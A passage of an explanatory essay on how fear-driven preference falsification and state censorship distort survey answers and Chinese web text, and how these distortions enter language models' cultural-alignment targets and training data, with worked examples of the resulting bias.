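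Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. But the encouraged students kept reading foreign news after the quizzes stopped, and when the free subscription ran out, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep it. By then they knew more about censored events, including some that the newsletters had never covered. They predicted lower economic growth, even though they could earn money for accurate guesses, and they were more sceptical of the government and more eager to change China's institutions. More of them planned to study abroad, but they were no more likely to plan a protest. When the researchers ranked all the students on these measures combined, the median student with both access and encouragement had moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

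Fear seems to explain little of this. The students knew that the software logged their browsing under participant numbers instead of names, yet 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women who took part used it to look at pornography at least once. Before handing out the software, Chen and Yang also ran a list experiment, which put distrust of the central government at 69.7 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent when students were asked directly. So there was no sign of hidden distrust at the start, and opinions still changed once the students read different news, as formed preferences should. The list experiment could have missed a modest gap between private and stated distrust, though, if it undercounted in the way Frye and colleagues found in Russia.

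The level of distrust is puzzling, because about 80 per cent of students in the 2013 survey at Peking University had rated their trust in the central government four or five out of five. The two studies differed in year, wording and choice of students, but the discrepancy is so large that neither figure is strong evidence of what Beijing students think. The comparisons between randomly chosen groups are more reliable, because odd wording would affect every group alike.

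Chen and Yang's explanation for the unused software resembles Elster's fable. The students had underestimated what foreign news was worth to them, so they did not look for it even when it was free. They came to trust it more and became willing to pay for it only after reading it for a while.

It is less clear that their values changed. If a student who has always wanted honest officials reads that some of them hid money abroad, she thinks worse of her government because her beliefs about it have changed, while her ideals may be the same as before. Value surveys ask about opinions that depend on such beliefs, like confidence in the government, as well as about values, like the importance of God. News probably changes answers to the first kind of question much more easily.

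### East Germans after reunification

Germany let researchers study what happened after the fear of repression ended. The Allies divided the country in 1945, and the eastern part lived under communism until reunification in 1990. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a large household survey that asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people needing care. The answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces".

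In 1997, seven years after reunification, people who had lived in the East were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to want the state to be wholly or mostly responsible for people's financial security. Fear cannot explain the difference, because the secret police were no longer there to punish East Germans who preferred private insurance. On these questions, forty-five years under an intrusive state had not turned East Germans against it. The preference was strongest among older people, who had spent longer under communism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln suggest indoctrination and habit as causes. They also found that East Germans were more inclined to think that social conditions decide how a person's life turns out, which was a tenet of communist teaching.

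The two groups were growing more alike by 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that if this continued at a steady pace, the difference would almost disappear within 20 to 40 years. About a third of the change would come from younger people replacing older ones and the rest from individuals changing their minds.

That forecast now looks optimistic. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, the gap had narrowed by 4 to 12 points since 1997, but on four of the five questions most of the narrowing had happened by 2002. After 2002, individuals' views on average converged no further. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, the gap over care for the sick would take another 98 years to close. Young people born after reunification were also more likely to favour the state if their parents were East German than if they were West German, so the preference had passed to people who never lived under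 the East German government.

Communism may not have caused the whole difference. About three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most eager to leave. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that a gap due to migration alone would not shrink as individuals spent more time under the new system. That was a good answer in 2002, but it is weaker for the part of the gap that has hardly changed since. Unemployment also matters, since controlling for local rates reduces the estimated effect of having lived in the East by roughly a quarter to a third.

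Narayan's objection is also relevant here. East Germans, unlike most West Germans, have lived under both systems, and some may have concluded that the old arrangements for childcare or pensions were better. Elster would call that learning. The survey answers show that the preference is sincere and long-lived, and that life in the East probably did much to shape it, but they cannot show that it is a mistake.

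Other researchers found that East Germans were also much less trusting than West Germans shortly after reunification. Trust counts towards a country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map, so repression can evidently shift that position even through answers that respondents have no reason to falsify.

### Support that depends on other people's support

The German preferences were sincere and changed slowly, but sincere opinions can also change quickly. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021, when Putin's ratings were unusually low but still above 50%. Before saying whether they supported him, some respondents read that two-thirds of Russians did, described as a strong and stable majority. Others read the same figure described as the lowest level in recent years. A control group read nothing.

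The flattering version had no detectable effect. The unflattering version lowered support for Putin by 6 to 11 points, mostly by moving people from "mainly support" to "mainly do not support". The share who completely supported him barely changed.

Kuran's theory suggests that hidden critics felt safer speaking once they learned that others agreed with them. If that were the whole explanation, support measured secretly should not have changed, because those critics would already have left Putin out of a secret count. Buckley and colleagues tested this in their largest survey, of 16,324 people, by following the text with a list experiment, in which people say how many leaders on a list they support but not which ones. Support fell by 12 points in the list experiment and by 11 when people were asked directly. The researchers conclude that people had sincerely changed their minds, perhaps because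 they took the bad ratings as a sign of a bad president, or because they like to agree with those around them.

The evidence favours that reading but does not settle it. The margin of error for the drop in the list result is about 4 to 20 points, so as much as 7 of the 11 points could still come from hidden critics speaking up. The team also excluded about a tenth of respondents, under a rule announced in advance, because their counts did not fit their direct answers. With everyone included, the drop was similar, at 13 points, but estimated support in the control group was 72 per cent from the list, compared with 56 per cent from direct answers. Few people can have been hiding support for Putin, so many must have miscounted. As with the other Russian lists, the estimated change in support is more credible than the estimated level.

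This result complicates the test of timing. A leader's ratings may collapse suddenly because people stop falsifying their preferences, or because sincere supporters no longer believe that everyone else shares their support. Speed alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so it is valuable to have a measure that keeps people's answers secret, taken before and after the change.

### How the two processes combine

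Some of the evidence is better explained by people hiding their preferences than by the regime shaping them. Baik and Shen found that professed loyalty jumped after the Shanghai purge within a single round of interviews, too fast for schools or newspapers to have changed convictions about obedience. The Chinese list experiments also point to hidden criticism of the central leadership, though exactly how much is hidden is uncertain. The German results fit preferences shaped by the regime, and so, with more doubt, do the two studies of Chinese students.

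These findings are compatible because preference falsification and sincere belief reinforce each other. The schoolteacher hides her doubts at work, so her pupils grow up hearing only what she says aloud. Those who come to believe it make honesty riskier for her, since they are a more dangerous audience than fellow doubters. If the fear ended tomorrow, she might answer the interviewer differently the same week, while some of her pupils would still believe the textbook in middle age. A survey of the city averages her guarded answer with their sincere ones.

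A person whose private values have changed can also misreport them. A man whose schooling has raised his trust in the government from two to three out of five may still tell an interviewer four. If a survey method kept his answer perfectly secret, he would say three, and researchers would be right to record that as his private preference.

The list-experiment estimates of support for Xi still include the effects of schooling and censorship. No survey can measure what Chinese people would think of him if they had grown up with a free press. That question may not have a definite answer, because a China with a free press since the 1980s would have had a different history and probably a different leader. Whether anyone should want a model to aim at these hypothetical views is a separate question.

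## How distorted survey answers become a model's target

The schoolteacher's guarded answer goes into a data file with those of several thousand other people, and nobody checks whether they meant what they said. A developer who wants a model to reflect her country's values downloads the file, counts how many people chose each option, and adjusts the model until its answers match those proportions.

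### From questionnaire to score

An early and influential version of this method came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions named GlobalOpinionQA. They took 353 of the questions from the WVS and the rest from Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. For each question they worked out a country's share for each option:

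share = respondents who chose the option / respondents who answered the question.

They then put the question to a language model, recorded the probability it gave to each option, and compared these probabilities with the survey shares using the Jensen-Shannon distance. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The model's similarity to a country is 1 minus the distance, averaged over all the questions.

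By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking it how someone from Russia would answer moved its answers closer to those of Russian respondents, but asking the questions in Russian did not. Some questions offer "don't know" as an option, so self-censorship can also become part of the target. If a tenth of respondents choose "don't know" out of caution, a model gets a perfect score only if it gives that option a tenth of its probability.

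GlobalOpinionQA only measures models. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) used survey answers to train them. The paper took 50 WVS questions on seven topics, including religion and political participation, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer as a particular culture would. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the target answer is "disagree" for English and "strongly agree" for Arabic. The Arabic answers are averages for Jordan and Iraq.

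Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so the team had GPT-4 write 500 reworded versions of the questions and kept the original answers. Each survey answer, along with any error in it, therefore appears about eleven times in the training data. The finished models, which cost about $6 per culture, beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent on average, mostly on tasks like detecting offensive language, which do not test whether a model states a population's views correctly.

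Other researchers put survey data into the prompt instead of changing the model. *Self-Alignment* (2024) shows the model some of a country's WVS answers as examples before asking it further questions. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) has the model play personas, which are short descriptions of people based on the demographic details of real respondents. The scoring still works in much the same way. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to directly compare a country's distribution of answers with that of a model playing personas, and calls the WVS particularly suitable for this.

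*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method. The researchers build each persona from one respondent's answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map, turning each answer into a sentence that begins with "You". The model then answers 35 other WVS questions as that person. The researchers average the results over many personas and score the average by its distance from the country's surveyed mean.

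They tested a dozen models on ten countries. For most combinations of model and country, these personas gave smaller errors than demographic personas or the country's name alone. The improvement was largest for countries that models usually predict badly, such as Ghana. The questions cover confidence in the government, the courts and the police, and willingness to join a demonstration. The ten countries include Jordan, where insulting the king is a crime, but not China, Russia or Iran.

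### What researchers assume about respondents

Abels and colleagues warn readers not to mistake simulated answers for real people's beliefs, but they treat the survey answers as the reference and do not mention preference falsification or the pressure to give acceptable answers. The main text of *CultureLLM* does not mention falsification either. Li and colleagues justify their use of the WVS with a theory from psychology that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour. This theory is little help with the schoolteacher, who praises the government to an interviewer and then teaches from the official textbook, because her stated attitude and her behaviour are consistent but neither shows what she thinks.

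Durmus and colleagues are more guarded, noting that opinion is hard to measure and that by relying on the two surveys they inherit "all the pros, cons, assumptions, and caveats" of survey research. That would include preference falsification, though they do not name it. Libovický explicitly states the assumption that people's survey answers reflect how they actually behave, but does not question it.

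Researchers also do not choose questions with respondents' safety in mind. Li and colleagues wanted questions that covered many topics and that a model could answer clearly. *Self-Alignment* leaves out two categories, economic values and the post-materialist index, because the questions would not convert into prompts. Abels and colleagues kept only questions with less than 20 per cent of answers missing in each country. This rule would exclude a question that many people were too afraid to answer, but not one to which they gave the approved answer out of fear. The Uzbek data on confidence in the government would pass, because hardly any answers are missing.

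The neglect is understandable, because much of this research set out to show that models favour Western opinions, and many of the gaps it found are too large for falsification to explain. When a survey asked Russians to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 83 per cent chose the economy. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave that answer a probability of about 1 per cent. Even if fear or politeness had added 30 points to the Russian figure, the model would still have been more than 50 points out. Smaller errors in the survey answers matter more when a developer trains a model to match those answers exactly.

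### A worked example

In the 2020 surveys in China, roughly 94 per cent of respondents said they supported the country's leader, and about 67 per cent really did, if one takes the list experiment at face value.

Engineers usually fine-tune a model by minimising its cross-entropy, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the training answers. Let p be the share of training answers that express support and q the probability that the model gives to support. The cross-entropy is

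L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

This is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.94, the best possible model expresses support 94 per cent of the time. The 67 per cent figure is not in the formula, so further training cannot recover it.

The table compares four models. The similarity score is the one used for GlobalOpinionQA, for this question alone and with logarithms to base 2.

| Model's support for the leader (per cent) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Similarity to the survey (higher is better) | Points from the reported 94 | Points from the private 67 |
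|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 0.443 | 0.70 | 27 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.306 | 0.82 | 14 | 13 |
| 94 | 0.227 | 1.00 | 0 | 27 |
| 99 | 0.286 | 0.88 | 5 | 32 |

The model that matches private opinion ranks last on every measure based on the survey. A developer would conclude that it was 27 points too low and train it towards the survey's figure of 94. The model whose answers show almost unanimous support ranks second, although it is the furthest from private opinion.

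Training on a single answer per question, as in *CultureLLM*, distorts the target further. If the only answer in the training data is "support", the loss is lowest when the model always expresses support, and the model no longer reflects even the 6 per cent who openly criticised the leader.

A bigger survey would not help. With 3,036 respondents, the number in China's latest WVS sample, the standard error of the 94 per cent figure is about 0.4 points if we treat them as a simple random sample. With 300,000 it would be 0.04 points. But the total error combines this random error with the bias:

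mean squared error = bias² + p(1 − p)/n.

Increasing the sample size does not reduce the 27-point bias. Three randomly chosen people who answered honestly would give an estimate with about the same typical error, since the square root of 0.67 × 0.33 / 3 is also 0.27. The larger sample is worse in one respect, because its narrow confidence interval, about 93 to 95 per cent, makes the wrong figure look well established.

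### Personas built from guarded answers

A developer who knew the size of the bias could subtract it from the national figure. Applying the same correction to every persona does not work if some groups exaggerate more than others, as better educated people in China seem to.

In the invented country below, 30 per cent of adults are graduates. Graduates support the government less than other adults but overstate their support by 35 points, while other adults overstate theirs by 10. The last column subtracts the national average overstatement, 17.5 points, from every reported figure.

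| Group | Private support (per cent) | Reported support (per cent) | Reported minus 17.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50 | 85 | 67.5 |
| Everyone else | 70 | 80 | 62.5 |
| Whole country | 64 | 81.5 | 64 |
| A city where 80 per cent are graduates | 54 | 84 | 66.5 |

The correction makes the national figure exactly right, but a model fitted to the corrected answers would still make a graduate persona more loyal than a non-graduate one, even though graduates are less loyal. Anyone who used the personas to simulate the city would overestimate its support by 12.5 points. The same could happen with ethnicity. Minorities in China seem to hide more opposition than the Han majority, so a Tibetan persona fitted to direct answers might well come out more loyal than a Han one.

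Personas built from individual answers have a different weakness. A cautious Jordanian might tell the interviewer that he would never sign a petition and that he has a great deal of confidence in the government. The method of Abels and colleagues would put his answer about petitions into the persona and score the model on how well it predicts his answer about the government. If caution shaped both answers, a model could score well by reproducing that caution. Nobody has measured how much of the method's success in Jordan, if any, comes from this. To find out, researchers would need private answers from some of the same respondents.

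Abels and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied much less than people's, and corrected for this statistically. If the model gives option k, with scale value r, the probability p, the corrected probability is proportional to

p^(1/T) × exp(βr).

Raising T spreads the answers out, and the researchers choose β to keep the average unchanged. The simulated population becomes about as varied as the surveyed one, but any bias in the average remains.

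### Errors in measuring the model

Critics of survey-based scoring have mostly worried about the model's answers, not the people's. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that a model's apparent values depend on trivial details of the test. They put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. In some versions they reversed the order of the options, and in some they asked for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

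By comparison, if 27 per cent of respondents moved up one step on a four-point question, the country's mean would rise by 0.09 on the same scale. So the instability that Khan and colleagues found can easily hide a serious case of falsification. A researcher can reduce the instability by asking the model each question in many formats and averaging the results, but this would not correct the error in the country's figure.

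Libovický shows that a model can match a country's average answers without matching how its people's answers go together. A small model from the French company Mistral came about as close to American averages as Western countries come to one another. But its answers to different questions were linked much more rigidly than those of any real population. The comparison covered patterns such as whether people who want a larger role for religion also want mothers to stay at home. On a measure of how far two such patterns differ, the model scored 1.62 against the American data, while no two of the human populations differed by more than 0.95. Scoring each question separately therefore overstates how well a model matches a country.

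Comparing patterns among answers is a better test of a model, but it also depends on honest respondents. Nervous respondents may give the approved answer to every political question, which makes those answers correlate regardless of what the respondents believe. The apparent link between Confucian values and trust in China's central government may be an example.

Errors by the model and by respondents get mixed up in a single score. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini whether 13 kinds of behaviour, including homosexuality, divorce and tax evasion, were justifiable. They used the wording and languages of the surveys in each country, China, Iran and Russia among them. The model agreed most with people in English-speaking and Western European countries. For any country, though, the measured gap is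 really the sum of two:

model − reported = (model − private) + (private − reported).

If Iranians overstate their disapproval of homosexuality, part of the gap between the model's answers and the survey's on that question is survey error, and a model could close it by moving further from Iranians' private views. Vicario and colleagues do not discuss falsification in their main text, but they specify that they measure how closely the model matches the survey, not how accurately it represents people.

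Even a distorted survey can expose a worse error in a model. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent, but only about 31 per cent of Russians surveyed chose that answer. A developer who had discarded the survey for fear of falsification could not have noticed the stereotype.

### Repairing the target

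The simplest repair is to drop the questions that respondents may be afraid to answer. Of the 35 questions that Abels and colleagues had their personas answer, 16 concern religion, the press, state institutions, protest or how the country should be governed. Without them, the profile would cover family, work, health and the economy reasonably well but include little about politics or faith. Users would still ask the model about both, and its answers would depend on its other training, including what it learned from the web. Dropping questions is a sensible way to produce a fair score on the remaining topics, but it does not give the model a better target on the missing ones.

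Safer ways of asking people could provide that target, but they have drawbacks. List experiments need placebo items and very large samples, so no survey could use them for several hundred questions. They also conceal each person's answer, so nobody could build individual personas from the results. Researchers could more realistically run list experiments on the five or ten most dangerous questions in a country and use the results to judge how far to trust the direct answers. Anonymous online surveys do produce individual answers, but as GAMAAN's work in Iran shows, the people who respond may be less afraid yet unrepresentative of the population.

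Statistical corrections only partly solve the problem. Following the same people over time can show changes in their trust in officials, but not how many trusted officials in the first place, which is the figure needed to align a model.

Emigrants can usually speak more freely, but they are not a random sample of their country's population. Suppose that 60 per cent of a country privately supports its government and that critics are three times as likely to leave as supporters. Only a third of the emigrants will be supporters, even if all of them answer honestly. Many will also have read foreign newspapers for years, so their answers may be closer to what people at home would think after a long period of freedom than to what those people privately think now. Some remain careful because they have relatives at home. Emigrants are most informative when they agree with the official line. If people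 who disliked the government enough to leave still share its views on, say, a disputed border, fear is probably not the main reason people at home express those views.

None of these methods gives a reliable single figure, which is a good reason to report a range. If 94 per cent report support and the overstatement could be 0 to 30 points, private support is between 64 and 94 per cent. For China, where the evidence suggests an overstatement of at least 10 points, the upper end would fall to 84 per cent and the reported figure would lie outside the range.

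When support is expressed as a range, a developer can rank two countries only if the lower end of one range is above the upper end of the other. Suppose that people in a freer country overstate their support by at most 5 points. If 60 per cent of them report support, their range is 55 to 60, so support is certainly higher in the country with the range of 64 to 94. If 80 per cent report it, their range is 75 to 80, which lies inside the other country's range, so the developer cannot tell which government is more popular.

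Survey answers from two repressive countries may still be comparable if they are distorted in similar ways. Suppose reported support is 94 per cent in one country and 75 per cent in the other, and each figure is overstated by 0 to 30 points. True support is then between 64 and 94 per cent in the first country and between 45 and 75 per cent in the second. These ranges overlap, but the ranking is wrong only if the first country's overstatement exceeds the second's by more than 19 points. A researcher with good reason to rule that out can keep the ranking without knowing either true figure.

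Ranges also affect the choice between models. In the worked example, the model at 94 scores better than the model at 67 if people answer honestly. It scores worse once the overstatement exceeds 13.5 points, because private support is then closer to 67. Blair and colleagues found an average overstatement of 14 points for authoritarian governments, just above that threshold, so in a typical case the survey would give a developer almost no basis for preferring either model.

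One could score models by how far they fall outside the range. The models at 67, 80 and 94 would all pass, and the model at 99 would miss by 5 points. This avoids penalizing a model for a correct answer, but the developer must still decide where in the 30-point range a model's output should fall.

### Preferences gathered from users

Developers can avoid opinion surveys by asking people which of several chatbot replies they prefer. The largest open multilingual collection of such choices is Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues at Meta released with their study of how people's preferences differ from models' replies. It contains 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English, made by 3,603 people. People also explained their choice in writing for 44 per cent of the comparisons.

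The replies came from a method designed to make them differ. When researchers sampled four replies independently from a model, only 15 per cent of the sets on average included one that leaned towards traditional values. That average rose to 60 per cent when they asked for four replies that represented diverse values. In tests where another model chose the preferred replies, fine-tuning on independently sampled replies barely shifted a model towards the chosen values. After fine-tuning on the more varied replies, the fine-tuned model's replies beat the original model's about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

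Choosing between replies probably exposes people less than answering a value survey. A woman who picks the secular reply to a question about grief has not told anyone that she doubts God exists, and she can say that she liked its tone. But the choices are not secret. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset worked through a data-labelling company for $28 to $90 an hour, and reviewers audited their written explanations. Such audits are good quality control where nobody minds what annotators choose, but annotators would have a reason to choose cautiously under a government that could demand the company's records.

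The risk is hypothetical so far, because all the participants came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and none came from China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia or Egypt. The dataset can reduce a developer's dependence on surveys in the five countries it covers, but falsification out of fear of the state is likely to be worst in other countries.

Extending this method to China would raise a further problem. Participants can prefer a reply that criticizes the Communist Party only if the researchers show them one, and a company operating under Chinese law may not be willing to do so. If all four replies praised the Party in different ways, participants could choose honestly and the data would still contain no criticism.

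## How censored and state-written text shapes a model

A language model learns most of its habits from web pages, before any developer fits it to survey answers. Some of those pages come from people like the schoolteacher, who has to register her social media account under her real identity. The training data depends on what she dares to post, what censors delete and what the government adds.

### What happens to a post

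For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites in 2011, soon after the posts appeared, and later checked which had been deleted. Censors had removed about 13 per cent. They were most likely to delete posts about events that might draw crowds onto the streets, and it made little difference whether the writer supported the government. They left up most posts that harshly criticised leaders and policies.

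This pattern of deletion leaves complaints in the text but removes attempts to act on them, so the surviving posts include plenty of anger about corrupt officials but little about villagers who organised against one. But censors may have tolerated less criticism than this suggests. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that much of the surviving criticism concerned policies on which the government had invited comments, and that critical posts on other subjects were more likely to be deleted. The data also predate Xi's rule.

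Chinese officials write posts as well as deleting them. In a 2017 article, King, Pan and Roberts used leaked emails from a district propaganda office to identify tens of thousands of posts that government employees had written while posing as ordinary users. They estimated that government employees across China write about 448 million such posts a year. Most of these praise the country or its achievements, and very few argue with critics.

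In *Censored* (2018), Roberts describes a milder method she calls friction. The government makes some information slow, expensive or awkward to reach, for example by blocking a foreign site that people can still open with special software. A company collecting training data can still copy the foreign page, but fewer people in China read it, so less Chinese text quotes it, argues with it or builds on it. Many people don't look for such information even when access is free, as Chen and Yang found with students in Beijing.

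Self-censorship is harder to see because it leaves no deleted posts. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel measured it in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), using more than 300 million tweets and data on Google searches. Prominent Saudis whom the state had imprisoned for what they wrote online criticised it less after their release, when they had good reason to think officials were watching. But their followers criticised the ruling family more, and other well-known critics carried on. In this case, repression left online text with less criticism from some of the most widely read critics, but no less dissent overall. A government that also frightened ordinary users would have a larger effect on the text.

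In an invented example that combines these processes, a thousand people would each write one post about their local government if nobody could punish them, and half the posts would be critical.

| Stage | Critical posts | Favourable posts | Critical share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes honestly | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| 200 critics stay silent and 100 write praise instead | 200 | 600 | 25 |
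| Censors delete 50 calls for a protest | 150 | 600 | 20 |
| Officials add 250 posts under ordinary names | 150 | 850 | 15 |

A base model that had learned this text well would produce a critical post about 15 per cent of the time. Even if a developer removed every official post, the critical share would rise only to 20 per cent, because the silence, false praise and deletions would still affect the data.

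### Government scripts in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces state-written text from Chinese newspapers into training data and then into models' answers. It reports six studies, five of them on China. Roberts is one of its seven authors.

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates. The first contained about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central authorities. Commercial newspapers had printed some of them as ordinary news. The second contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi's political thought.

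They compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set made from a huge public archive of web pages. It holds about 189 million Chinese documents. To detect copying, they looked for five-word sequences that appeared in both an article and a web page. If the article has *a* different sequences, the page has *b*, and they share *c*, the similarity is roughly

c / √(ab).

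The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. An article and a page with 400 sequences each would have to share at least 80 of them. Two assistants checked pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86 per cent of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's site. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share rose to between 3 and 24 per cent, depending on the keyword, while pages about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. The overall figure therefore understates the influence of official text on the subjects that matter most to the government. The true overall share is probably higher too, because the two collections contain only part of what the state writes. A check against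 the output of the state news agency and the main evening news programme found more matches.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and one for reading fiction. Most matching pages repeated passages of official wording rather than whole articles. For example, a school notice could match if it included a few sentences pasted from a Party announcement, even if the teacher who typed it believed none of it.

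OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised official phrases. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many that were common elsewhere on the Chinese web. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether its continuation matched the real one, allowing for small differences. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases.

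To check whether the political slogans were easy to guess, the researchers looked at how each opening continued in a large sample of web text. Of the ordinary openings, 44 per cent had only one continuation, compared with 6 per cent of the official ones, so the official phrases were generally harder to guess. The models' training data therefore very probably included them. But a model that can complete a slogan does not necessarily produce answers that agree with it.

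### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers could not retrain a commercial model, so they used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in a version with 13 billion parameters. It had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents in separate runs:

- news articles that the government had scripted
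- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones on broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX of similar length, after removing those that overlapped with state-coordinated media

After every 6,400 training examples, the researchers saved a copy of the model and taught it to answer questions, using the same set of mostly English instructions for every copy. They then asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original Llama 2, which had received the same instructions but no extra Chinese text, and picked the answer more favourable to China.

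If the extra text had no effect, each copy would win about half of these comparisons. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted examples won almost 80 per cent. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 examples of ordinary web text said it is. The copy trained on as many examples of unscripted news denied it and described a mixed system, while the copy trained on scripted news said China is a democracy.

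The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Some features of the experiment probably enlarged the effect. The model saw the scripted news after everything else, and models tend to retain recent material better. When the researchers translated the instructions into Chinese, the effect shrank. But they got similar results with a newer Llama model and when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own. The experiment is good evidence that scripted text can shift a model's answers, but it cannot show how large the shift is in a commercial model, which has learned from far more text.

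The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. It was weaker in languages such as Spanish. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones. This suggests that a model learns much of its political tone separately for each writing system.

A connection between training text and political stance also appears in models trained mostly on English, where no government scripted the text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the stances of training documents with the stances of three open models on eight issues, including migration and welfare. The correlation was 0.88, and the link was already strong in most of the base models. However, a correlation across eight issues is weaker evidence than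 an experiment.

### Asking the same question in Chinese and English

Mia Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that warnings about Chinese influence on AI have mostly concerned models built in China. Waight and colleagues tested American models. If these models had learned from state-coordinated media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, such as whether Xi is a good leader and whether China's legislature represents the people. They put the answers into one language through translation, and nine assistants who did not know each answer's original language chose the one that reflected better on its subject. The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China, compared with 52.8 per cent, which is close to chance,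 on questions about other countries and their leaders.

The team then had models judge the answers, which allowed more comparisons. The answer in Chinese was more favourable in 69 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the larger difference. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of questions. Training text may not fully explain that difference, because DeepSeek also has legal duties that American companies do not.

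Researchers' questions may differ from those of ordinary users, so the fifth study used questions that real people had asked. It took 822 questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The Chinese answers were again more favourable. Of 98 conversations about Chinese politics that the researchers examined closely, 46 asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, and 29 asked for information or an opinion. One of the schoolteacher's pupils could use an American chatbot for an essay on the Party and get back phrases from the textbook. If he posted the essay online, a later model might learn from it.

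These comparisons measure the difference between a model's answers in two languages, and neither set of answers is a neutral baseline. English-language newspaper coverage of China has its own slant. Even going by the list experiments, most Chinese people probably do support the central leadership, so a model that accurately reflected their private opinions would often give favourable answers. The audits can't show whether the Chinese or the English answers are closer to those opinions.

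### Other countries and newer models

In the sixth study, researchers looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries. They chose countries that are home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of the national language, such as Turkey, Vietnam and Finland. Egypt and Mexico would not qualify, because most speakers of Arabic and Spanish live elsewhere. For each country, the researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions about its leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language.

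They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similarly favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so.

Models are less fluent in Turkmen or Tajik than in Danish, and poor fluency might make their answers blander and politer. The researchers tested for this by asking about the United States in the same languages, and the pattern largely disappeared. The pattern held when they compared each national language with Spanish instead of English, and when they used other measures of media freedom. However, the index groups very different countries together. India and Turkmenistan both fall into its lowest category, although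 India has competitive elections and a large private press.

The commercial models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, a co-author, says the team repeated the main tests in 2026 with current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and the favourability of answers in the national language was −0.89. Press freedom therefore accounts statistically for about four-fifths of the variation between countries (the correlation squared is 0.79). Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* shows the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

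Every current model in the replication still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed official phrases far more often than the older ones. Larger models generally memorise more, so this increase does not mean that companies have added more propaganda. The original team ran the replication, which has not gone through the journal's peer review, but its code and data are public. The results make it unlikely that the original findings were a quirk of older models.

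### Might the writers mean what they write?

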